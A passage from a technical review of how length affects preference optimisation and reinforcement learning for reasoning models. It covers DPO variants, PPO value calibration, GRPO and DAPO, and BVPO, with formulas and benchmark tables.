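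Xiao and colleagues prove that training on equal-length prefixes can lead to the same optimal model as training on whole responses. The proof needs an extra term for the expected value of continuing from the point where each response is cut, which nobody can calculate directly. POET omits this term, assuming that the better response is already better at the cut. To test this assumption, they had models complete the shortened responses and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the data.

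On AlpacaEval 2, POET raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 12.9% to 24.7% for a model based on Mistral-7B and from 16.9% to 28.4% for one based on Llama-3-8B. Shortening alone does not explain the gain. When Xiao and colleagues halved each Mistral response, which left the two responses in a pair unequal in length, DPO reached only 17.2%. When they made the two responses equal in length before halving them, it reached 24.9%.

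POET's assumption is much weaker for reasoning. Suppose the first mistake in the 12,000-token trace is at token 9,000. POET would cut the trace at token 4,000 and train the model to avoid 4,000 tokens of sound work. If the chosen trace is the longer one because the model catches and corrects an error, the cut may remove the correction. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit mathematics, where the final answer determines which response is better. They add that developers rarely use DPO-like methods for such tasks, but several of the studies in this section use them.

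SamPO also equalises length, but calculates the reward from a random subset of tokens. In a comparison with POET, it raised DPO's win rate on the Mistral model to 22.4%, not far behind POET. SamPO might suit reasoning better than POET because it can sample from the end of a trace as well as the beginning, but this comparison used only chat data.

The table applies each remedy to the two examples. In the first two columns of margins, each chosen token gains 0.01 and each rejected token loses 0.01. In the last column, every token loses 0.01.

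| Loss | Two 100-token answers | Two 10,000-token traces | 4,000 tokens chosen, 12,000 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 8 |
| Length-normalised DPO, β = 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| DPO with a length penalty, α = 0.001 | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |
| DPO on equal-length prefixes | 0.2 | 20 | 0 |

All of the remedies can remove the false margin between traces of unequal length, but only division stops long pairs from saturating early.

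### Two methods that teach opposite lessons about length

Some developers deliberately use preference pairs to teach models to write longer responses. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) marks long traces as chosen, on the theory that models reason better when they write more. Its method, ThinkPO, starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on long traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The chosen responses are those same traces, and the rejected ones are short solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. In 8,080 of the 10,080 pairs, both responses reach the same answer, so the label mostly reflects length and style.

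Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters using DPO at β = 0.01, at which two 10,000-token traces in the first example would have a margin of 2. For a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned themselves, they report that accuracy rose by an average of 8.6% and outputs became 25.9% longer. The 8.6% is an average of relative changes on five benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.4%. Most of the 8.6% comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved eight of 30 problems instead of six.

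Hong and colleagues teach the reverse, to save computation. From their 16 samples per problem, they kept the problems that the model had solved every time, 988 of them for the 7-billion-parameter model. They marked the shortest solution as chosen and the longest as rejected. Their method, Length Controlled Preference Optimization (LCPO), has its own loss:

L_LCPO = −log σ( log [p_w / (1 − p_w)] − log [p_l / (1 − p_l)] )

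where p is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which makes it a typical token probability for the response. The loss compares log-odds, which change quickly when p is close to 1. If p is 0.9 for both responses, a gain of 0.01 per chosen token and a loss of 0.01 per rejected token give a margin of about 0.2 at any length.

Training ran for 50 steps on about 400 pairs. Including generating the samples, this took about ten hours on one A100 graphics processor. Across six maths benchmarks, outputs became 54% shorter for the 7-billion-parameter model and 57% shorter for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points for the larger model and rose by 0.1 for the smaller.

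Both groups tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives its accuracy and average output length in tokens before and after training. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | ThinkPO: accuracy | ThinkPO: length | LCPO: accuracy | LCPO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 87.4% → 91.2% | 2,577 → 3,021 | 92.2% → 91.4% | 4,223 → 2,033 |
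| AIME 2024 | 56.7% → 43.3% | 11,419 → 12,875 | 51.5% → 48.8% | 13,411 → 6,892 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.0% → 49.5% | 4,895 → 5,604 | 49.0% → 52.5% | 9,237 → 4,301 |
| GSM8K | 87.2% → 87.6% | 619 → 668 | 91.8% → 93.0% | 1,677 → 796 |

Each method moved response length in the intended direction on every benchmark, but the effect on accuracy is much less clear. ThinkPO's best result, 91.2% on MATH-500, is lower than the 92.2% that Hong and colleagues measured for the same model before any preference training. The two groups evaluated the model differently, and that affected the score more than ThinkPO did. On AIME, ThinkPO's drop is four questions out of 30. Hong and colleagues averaged 16 runs on AIME, so their smaller drop of 2.7 points is more likely to be real.

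ThinkPO and LCPO could each suit different models. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of individual samples first rises with average output length and then falls. As outputs get longer, a model's most common answer is more often correct, but its samples scatter more widely around that answer. ThinkPO would then help a model that writes too little, and LCPO would help one that writes too much. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the table shows both methods applied to the same model. A simpler reading is that large changes in output length have little effect on that model's accuracy on most of these problems.

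### Whether length normalisation is enough

LCPO still halved the length of the outputs, although its loss uses a per-token average and so length does not inflate its margins. Normalising by length removes an arithmetical side effect from the loss, but a model can still learn to favour short responses if the chosen responses in the data are consistently short.

A model can learn to write shorter solutions even from wrong ones. Hong and colleagues also trained the larger model on problems for which all 16 of its solutions were wrong, again using the shortest as the preferred response. Outputs on MATH-500 became 26% shorter and accuracy stayed at 92.0%. They take this as a sign that LCPO tolerates wrong labels. It also means that a preference pair can greatly change a model's behaviour without teaching it any mathematics.

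It is harder to say whether a normalised loss learns better than a summed one. In Hong and colleagues' comparison on the same pairs, DPO shortened outputs on MATH-500 by 33%, SimPO by 11% and LCPO by 52%. But they trained SimPO with one-tenth the learning rate of the other two, which may explain much of its weak result. They also limited training sequences to 2,300 tokens. The chosen traces averaged 2,232 tokens, so the software must have cut or dropped many of the longer, rejected traces. If it cut them, training compared finished solutions with the openings of longer ones, much as in POET. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how these losses behave on traces of 10,000 tokens.

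POET's results suggest that normalisation leaves part of the problem unsolved even in chat. Adding POET to SimPO raised the win rate from 20.0% to 24.2% on the Mistral model and from 28.0% to 33.8% on the Llama model. However, on another dataset, where cutting the responses reversed their ranking more often, POET lowered SimPO's win rate by 2.8 points.

A more direct approach is to pair traces of similar length, so that length does little to predict which trace is preferred. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B, another reasoning model, on three sets of 1,000 pairs with average length differences of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 tokens. Training on the set with the smallest difference gave the best overall score, but nearly all of the advantage came from three or four AIME questions. On the other four benchmarks, the averages for the three sets were within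 0.6 points of each other.

Token counts are also a poor measure of how much reasoning a trace contains. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ChainPrune* that the correct solution with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps in only 34% of cases. In their example, one response adds 147 + 264 + 189 + 200 in 242 tokens and 13 steps, while another uses 348 tokens but only 6 steps. They therefore choose traces that are short by both measures and train with DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen trace. On two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this cut tokens by 28% and steps by 27% without lowering accuracy overall. Every rejected trace in their data is longer than the chosen one, so dividing the loss by length would not remove the preference for short traces.

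The argument against treating all pairs alike assumes that long traces make pairs more unequal, and the arithmetic of the margin supports this. Under a summed loss, two pairs with the same quality gap can have very different weights just because their lengths differ. A developer can correct much of this by changing the loss, without discarding any pairs. The selection rule in SAGE needs a similar correction, which Wu and colleagues make by dividing by length when they score pairs.

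## Reinforcement learning when the reward comes thousands of tokens later

Length causes a different problem in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO applies a pair's label to every token at full strength, whereas PPO receives a single reward after the last token and estimates from it how much credit each earlier token deserves. The standard method of estimating this credit fails on long traces. Developers have responded either by repairing PPO or by switching to algorithms closely related to DPO that compare several traces for the same prompt.

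### How PPO spreads one reward over many tokens

PPO trains a second network, the value model, alongside the language model. The value model reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward that the finished response will get. Let V_t be its prediction just before token t, and R the actual reward. Leaving out the KL penalty, token t changes the prediction by

δ_t = V_t+1 − V_t (for the last token, R minus the final prediction)

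If the prediction is 0.6 and a sign error brings it down to 0.2, the token with the error has a δ of −0.4. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from token t onwards, with less weight on later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_t+1 + λ² δ_t+2 + …

The sum is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse things went than the value model predicted. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. It also clips the updates, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the model wrote the trace.

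With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t is R − V_t. Every token's advantage then includes the full final reward, but that reward also depends on everything the model sampled afterwards, so the estimate is noisy. A smaller λ reduces the noise by relying more on the value model. The common default of 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode.

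In a reasoning trace the reward comes only at the end, and it is multiplied by λⁿ for a token n places earlier. With λ = 0.95, 60% of the reward is left after 10 tokens and 0.6% after 100. After 1,000 tokens the factor is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

A good value model could make up for this, because the sign error would get its −0.4 at once, however far it was from the end. But developers usually train the value model on targets calculated with the same λ. A thousand tokens from the end, the reward has practically no direct effect on those targets either, so the value model mostly learns to match its own later predictions.

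### Why PPO made reasoning traces shorter

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths problems with standard PPO. Soon after training started, the model's outputs became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The verifier could not be the cause, because it checked only the final answer and did not reward short traces. The remaining possible cause was the advantages. Yuan, Yue and colleagues plotted them against token position and found that they were most positive for the earliest tokens.

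They trace this to how developers usually initialise the value model, by copying a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and tends to give unfinished text a low score because it is unfinished. A value model should instead predict how the response will eventually turn out. If it starts as a copy of the reward model, its prediction rises as the response nears completion, whether or not the reasoning is any good.

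Suppose the prediction rises by 0.001 per token for this reason alone. Every δ is then 0.001 too high. With λ = 0.95, the errors add up to 0.02 for a token far from the end, but only 0.008 for one ten tokens from the end. PPO therefore reinforces whatever the model writes early on, and reinforces later tokens less. Yuan, Yue and colleagues infer that this shortens the outputs.

Their remedy, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. The first is to pretrain the value model. Before training the language model, they freeze it, sample responses from it and train the value model to predict the actual rewards, with λ = 1. With this change the outputs no longer collapsed, which is the best evidence for their diagnosis. At the same point in later training, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

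The second part is to use separate λ settings for the value model and the language model. The value model keeps λ = 1, so its target at every token is the undecayed final reward. The language model uses a smaller λ to limit noise. Values of 0.95 and 0.99 gave 41.3% and 41.9% on AIME, while 0.9 gave 34.3% and 1.0 gave 29.4%.

The table shows accuracy on AIME with context limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. GRPO is an algorithm without a value model.

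| Method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | – |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4% | – |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The score without separate settings is the same as the score with λ = 1 for both networks. That comparison therefore seems to show the benefit of reducing noise for the language model more than the harm of decay to the value model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides separate evidence on decay, reporting that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1.

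VC-PPO's lead over GRPO is less certain than its lead over PPO, and was large only on AIME. On Codeforces programming problems, VC-PPO scored 12.8% and GRPO 12.6%. On GPQA's science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead, with 49.4% against 48.8%. GRPO's results also vary a lot between laboratories. DeepSeek reported 47% on AIME using GRPO on the same base model, only slightly below VC-PPO.

### VAPO's additions

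*VAPO* (2025), from the same team at ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adds five more changes. The most relevant to length is a λ that depends on the number of tokens l in the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token trace, a token 500 places from the end receives 37% of the reward, where a fixed λ of 0.95 would pass on almost nothing. But the reward always fades over the same proportion of the trace. The first token still receives only about two billionths of it, so VAPO depends on a well-trained value model for most of the trace.

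The other four changes do not involve the value model. VAPO raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, because at 20% a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before being clipped. It also weights all tokens in a batch equally, adds a supervised loss on correct traces, and samples 16 traces for each of 512 prompts instead of one trace for each of 8,192.

The ablation removes one change at a time. Scores are for AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

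| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without sampling several traces per prompt | 55% |
| Without the supervised loss on correct traces | 54% |
| Without equal token weights | 53% |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46% |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45% |
| Without separate λ settings | 33% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Standard PPO | 5% |

The three changes to how PPO assigns credit account for three of the four largest drops. The seven drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between standard PPO and VAPO, so the changes depend on one another. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60% or 61%, which suggests that the larger differences are not due to chance. A five-point difference is harder to judge on a test with 30 problems.

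Sampling several traces per prompt helped slightly, even though the total number of traces stayed the same. *VAPO* attributes the benefit to the contrast between correct and incorrect traces for the same problem, the kind of contrast that a preference pair also provides.

### GRPO and groups of traces

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, uses that contrast to do without a value model. For each prompt it samples a group of G traces from the current model, scores them and calculates one advantage per trace:

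A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in the trace gets this same advantage, so the reward does not decay with distance. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dropping the value model also reduces the number of large networks held in memory from three to two. The drawback is that GRPO, like DPO, cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a trace.

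With a verifier that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the advantages depend only on how many of the G traces are correct. If this number is k, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

In a group of eight traces with one correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation s is 0.331, so the correct trace has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = 2.65 and each incorrect one has −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. With four correct traces, s is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight traces are correct, or all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero in these cases.

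Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what these advantages add up to. Ignoring clipping and division by length, the update for one prompt is exactly

s × [average of ∇ log π over the correct traces − average of ∇ log π over the incorrect traces]

The bracket has the same form as the one in DPO's gradient, with averages in place of single responses. Of the four Natalia traces, A and D are correct and B and C are incorrect, so GRPO's update is 0.5 times the average of the directions for the four possible correct-incorrect pairs.

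| Correct traces out of eight | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Weight of the prompt, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

With GRPO, a model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and nothing from a group of traces that all get the same reward.

Such uninformative groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is uninformative with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, that is 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would produce no gradient. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and no practical group size would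 help with those.

### Dropping prompts that give no gradient

ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) adds a filter called dynamic sampling to GRPO. It samples 16 traces for each prompt and discards the prompt for that step if all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, because such a prompt contributes no gradient. It then draws new prompts until the batch is full. Without the filter, fewer prompts contribute a gradient as the model learns to solve more problems on every attempt, and the updates become noisier.

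Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from any of DAPO's five changes, but dynamic sampling was added last, and the gains might have differed in another order. It also requires more samples, 3.5 times as many in a simulation by Bay and Yearick that represented the model's ability on each problem as a single number. *DAPO* argues that training need not take longer, because the few longest traces usually determine how long generation takes.

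Groups with only incorrect traces give no gradient in GRPO because the verifier's score is too coarse. A trace that goes wrong in its last line gets the same zero as one that goes wrong in its first. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) differentiates between incorrect traces, and reports that training on these all-incorrect groups can improve reasoning.

### Length and difficulty biases in GRPO

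GRPO's normalisation also has two side effects on its weights, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls biases. The first comes from dividing each trace's loss by its length, which makes a token count for less in a longer trace, as in length-normalised DPO. Each token therefore gets a larger reward in a shorter correct trace and a smaller penalty in a longer incorrect one, so GRPO favours shorter traces among correct traces and longer ones among incorrect traces.

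This offers another explanation for the growth in trace length during reinforcement learning, which researchers often take as a sign of better reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some support by showing that models trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

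Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. Incorrect responses then stopped getting longer, and accuracy did not drop. *DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight. That change added only one point on AIME but made training more stable.

The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO also drops. The division narrows the relative gap in weight between hard and medium prompts, but hard prompts still get less weight. A group with one correct trace in eight has a weight of 0.33, against 0.50 for an even split. Without the division, the weights would be s², or 0.11 and 0.25. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true of the one correct trace in eight, whose advantage is 2.65, but not of the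 group as a whole.

Whether dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is a fault depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the average success rate, so an improvement from 5% to 6% counts as much as one from 50% to 51%. With the division, the first improvement counts more than twice as much as the second. A developer who wants the model to make progress on hard problems may therefore prefer to keep it.

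### GRPO compared with DPO

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with binary correctness rewards and no clipping, the GRPO and DPO gradients are both weighted averages over pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. They differ only in the weights, which are positive for both methods.

However, DPO weights a pair by its margin, while GRPO weights a prompt by how often the current model solves it. Because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, a pair of 10,000-token traces can saturate after a tiny change per token, even if the model still fails the problem most of the time. In GRPO, the prompt keeps its weight until the model's traces start to receive the same reward.

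*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind SAGE) took the similarity to its limit by running GRPO with groups of two traces. If one trace is correct and the other is not, they form a preference pair with advantages of +1 and −1. Otherwise the prompt contributes nothing. Compared with groups of 16, this kept 98.1% of the average performance on maths benchmarks with an eighth of the traces and 21% of the training time. This works partly because each problem gets new pairs in later passes over the data, so its success rate still determines how often it contributes.

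Groups of two did consistently worse on the model most relevant here, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though this does not show in the average. The model took four times as long to train as the others in the comparison, presumably because it writes the longest traces. With groups of two, its average accuracy was 0.5 to 2.1 points lower on all five benchmarks, and it solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts, against 56.4% with groups of 16. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports higher accuracy with groups of eight than with groups of two.

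If the two losses are so similar, the remaining difference is where the traces come from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this difference at Meta with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, the model generated all its traces before training. In online DPO, it generated new ones after every update, and in the semi-online versions after every 10 or 100 updates. Each pair consisted of a random correct trace and a random incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on three maths tests.

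| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, new traces every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, new traces every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Training on fresh traces clearly helped, whereas choosing between DPO and GRPO made almost no difference. The offline traces came from the same model before training, so their only disadvantage was age. Pairs lose value as the model changes, but slowly enough that traces up to 100 updates old worked as well as new ones.

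Lanchantin and colleagues also tried averaging DPO's loss over every correct–incorrect pair for a prompt, and found no substantial change from using one random pair. Adding GRPO's loss made no substantial difference either. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) proposes a similar combination, adding a DPO loss on pairs drawn from GRPO's own groups.

These experiments used one model, which wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than long reasoning traces. When the reference model stayed fixed while the model in training changed, online DPO's response lengths were liable to collapse, and the validation reward fell with them. This problem may be worse on longer traces. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), offline DPO's average score on seven maths benchmarks ranged from 34.6% to 47.9% depending on the learning rate alone. A badly chosen learning rate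 could easily produce a gap as large as the one between offline and online DPO. Developers can also use DPO first and then reinforcement learning, as they did for Olmo 3.

### Consequences for fixed preference pairs

DAPO's filter removes only groups whose gradient is exactly zero, which loses no information and makes room in the batch for prompts the model can learn from. In DPO, even a saturated pair has a small gradient, and most other pairs have a substantial one. Discarding them loses some training signal, so DAPO's success doesn't justify discarding preference pairs.

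Fixed datasets have usually been through a similar filter already. A verifier-labelled pair needs both a correct and an incorrect trace, so Pang and colleagues dropped problems that their model always solved. But DAPO repeats the test at every step, while a fixed dataset keeps the pairs for a problem even after the model learns to solve it early in training. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, but their remedy was to generate new traces, which offline training is meant to avoid.

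GRPO weights prompts, so it also gives little basis for choosing among the pairs for a given problem. Apart from the effect of length, all correct–incorrect pairs within a group count equally. The finding that one random pair did as well as all of them suggests the choice may not matter much when the traces are fresh. With old traces, or traces from another model, some pairs may contrast texts the current model would never write.

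GRPO and DPO weight examples differently. GRPO gives the most weight to problems the model solves half the time and none to problems it always fails. DPO gives a pair more weight as its margin becomes more negative, and the gradient utility in SAGE is highest when the model is confidently wrong. These weights measure different things, since a model can rank a pair wrongly and still solve the problem reliably. But GRPO's results on reasoning don't support the idea that the examples a model gets most wrong are the most useful.

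## Judging the answer while training the reasoning

When people or reward models compare two chat responses from a reasoning model, they usually see only the final answers. DPO then applies the resulting label to the whole output, including the trace. In an early example, *Thinking LLMs* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes down its thoughts before it responds, a judge scores only the responses, and DPO trains the model on both. At first, asking for thoughts lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to about 17%. After three rounds of training, the model reached 52.5%, while the best model trained the same way without thoughts reached 48.4%. Labels on answers can therefore teach a model to write more useful traces.

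However, the label is a judgement of the answer, and the model could have reached the same answer through many other traces.

### The probability of an answer

Write c for the trace and a for the final answer, so that the response y is c followed by a. A preference between two answers concerns the probability that the model gives each of them by any route:

π(a | x) = sum over all traces c of π(c | x) × π(a | x, c)

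The loss that matches the judge's task is DPO's usual loss with π(y | x) replaced by π(a | x), the marginal probability of the answer, for both the trained model and the reference model.

Nobody can compute the sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 traces of exactly 1,000 tokens. Sampling a few traces does not help much when the answer is several hundred words long, because hardly any other trace would lead to exactly the same words. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) replaces the sum with a lower bound that tightens as the number of sampled traces grows.

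The marginal probability is easier to estimate for short maths answers. In the Natalia example, π(72 | x) is the share of attempts that end in 72, which a developer can estimate by counting. GRPO comes close to using the marginal probability, since the average of ∇ log π over a group's correct traces estimates the gradient of log π(72 | x). *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) removes some of the noise in such estimates by calculating the probability of the known correct answer after each sampled trace, instead of sampling an answer. Some noise remains because the method still has to sample the traces.

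### One answer reached by two traces

DPO avoids the sum by using log π(c, a | x) for the one trace in the dataset. Traces A and D in the Natalia example both end in 72. Suppose they are the only traces that do, and that training changes their probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.200 | 0.240 | +0.18 |
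| Trace D | 0.002 | 0.001 | −0.69 |
| Answer 72 by either trace | 0.202 | 0.241 | +0.18 |

The model has become more likely to answer 72. If the chosen response in the dataset contains A, its implicit reward reflects this increase almost exactly. If it contains D, the implicit reward is negative, as though the model had moved away from the right answer. DPO then gives the pair more weight and trains the model towards a wording it hardly ever produces.

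The correct gradient is an average over traces:

∇ log π(a | x) = sum over c of π(c | x, a) × ∇ log π(c, a | x)

Before training, A has a weight of 99% in this average and D has 1%, which are also the chances that a sampled response ending in 72 contains A or D. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight in DPO, the gradient from a single trace is therefore right on average, provided that the judge chose the pair by its answers alone. It is noisy because each answer comes with only one trace. Later in training it also becomes biased, because the traces come from an older version of the model and each pair's weight depends on which trace is in the dataset.

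Real reasoning traces are so long that each one is extremely improbable, and none dominates the average as A does here. This is also a problem for selection methods such as SAGE, which may give a pair a high score because it contains an unusual trace, when another trace leading to the same answer would have given it a low score.

### Mixing in answers without a trace

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, try to reduce this noise with Bias-Variance Optimized Preference Optimization (BVPO). BVPO adds a second DPO loss on answers that the model wrote without reasoning. To get these answers, the software inserts the marker that closes the thinking block before the model has written anything, so the trace is empty. BVPO then mixes the gradients of the two losses:

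g = α × g_trace + (1 − α) × g_empty

For given answers, g_empty does not depend on the sampled traces. Trace sampling therefore adds α² times as much variance to g as it does to g_trace, or a quarter as much at α = 0.5.

A lower variance is not enough to make the mixture better. Halving the gradient would reduce its variance by the same factor, and α = 0 would remove the trace noise entirely by ignoring the traces. The mixture helps only if g_empty points in roughly the same direction as the gradient of the marginal loss. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for the α that minimises the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias:

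α* = [V_empty − C + |b_empty|² − b_trace · b_empty] / average of |g_trace − g_empty|²

Here V_empty is the variance of g_empty, C is the covariance of the two gradients, and each b is a bias, the difference between a gradient's average and the true marginal gradient. If the result is outside the range from 0 to 1, the nearer endpoint is best. With α*, the mixture is at least as accurate as the better of the two gradients.

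If g_trace is unbiased and the two gradients vary independently, α* simplifies to the error of g_empty divided by the sum of both errors. The table shows what this implies if g_trace has a variance of 10 and g_empty has a variance of 1.

| Squared bias of g_empty | Error of g_trace alone | Error of g_empty alone | α* | Error at α* | Error at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
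| 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 91 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 25.3 |

In the last row, an even mixture is much worse than using the traces alone.

Zhu and colleagues set α to 0.5 in all their experiments instead of calculating α*, so their guarantee does not apply to the version of BVPO that they tested. They could hardly have calculated α*, because its formula contains the biases, and measuring a bias requires the marginal gradient, which nobody can compute.

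The theory may also overstate how much noise matters in practice. BVPO trains on batches of 128, and averaging over a batch divides the variance by 128 but leaves the bias unchanged. In the middle row of the table, this would raise α* from 0.50 to 0.99. Zhu and colleagues' convergence bound counts the squared bias in full but multiplies the variance by the learning rate and by a constant for how sharply the loss curves, so noise matters less at smaller learning rates. Minimising the mean squared error is optimal for training only if the learning rate times that constant is 1.

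### BVPO's results

Zhu and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat instructions, and had each model write five responses to each prompt. A reward model scored only the final answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair. The researchers built a second set of pairs from responses with empty traces. Training lasted one epoch, with sequences of up to 4,096 tokens.

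The experiments used three models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces but not on human preferences. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, scored by win rate against an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-adjusted win rate, and the last column gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard, with trace | Arena-Hard, empty trace | AlpacaEval 2, with trace | Maths |
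|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 16.3% | 16.7% | 18.4% | 60.5% |
| 7B | DPO | 19.1% | 17.7% | 20.4% | 61.0% |
| 7B | BVPO | 24.2% | 24.5% | 25.5% | 62.3% |
| 1.5B | none | 4.4% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 44.7% |
| 1.5B | DPO | 5.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 47.8% |
| 1.5B | BVPO | 8.7% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 48.7% |
| 8B | none | 65.4% | 65.2% | 39.6% | 74.7% |
| 8B | DPO | 68.7% | 61.6% | 44.3% | 75.2% |
| 8B | BVPO | 71.5% | 66.8% | 45.9% | 76.1% |

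BVPO did better than DPO in every column. It also beat SimPO, whose scores with traces were close to DPO's.

There is some evidence that noise from the traces explains BVPO's advantage over DPO. Zhu and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, with and without traces, and measured how much their log-probabilities varied. The variance was 10.2 times as large with traces for the 7B model, 3.7 times for the 1.5B model and 1.2 times for the 8B model. BVPO's advantage on Arena-Hard falls in the same order, from 5.1 to 3.6 to 2.8 points. But this is a sample of only three models, and the variance of log-probabilities is only a rough proxy for the variance of gradients. Some of the extra variance also reflects length, since the responses with traces were 1.9 to 3.2 times as long.

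### Other explanations for the gain

BVPO also trains on two pairs per prompt, one with traces and one without. The DPO runs probably used only the pairs with traces, in which case BVPO had twice as much preference data.

The extra pairs also give the model direct practice at writing good answers, the skill the chat benchmarks measure. The untuned 7B model did about as well on Arena-Hard without a trace as with one, so what it learns from answering directly could easily carry over to answering with a trace. The 8B model's results also fit this explanation. Training it with DPO lowered its Arena-Hard score with an empty trace from 65.2% to 61.6%, whereas BVPO, which directly trains the model to answer with an empty trace, raised it to 66.8%.

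Zhu and colleagues did not test other values of α, train on the empty-trace pairs alone or give DPO twice as many pairs with traces. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of less noise from the effect of more practice. Reinforcement learning is another way to deal with the noise, because it samples new traces throughout training. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to reason at length before answering, using online reinforcement learning with a reward model fitted to preferences. They report gains of 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks.

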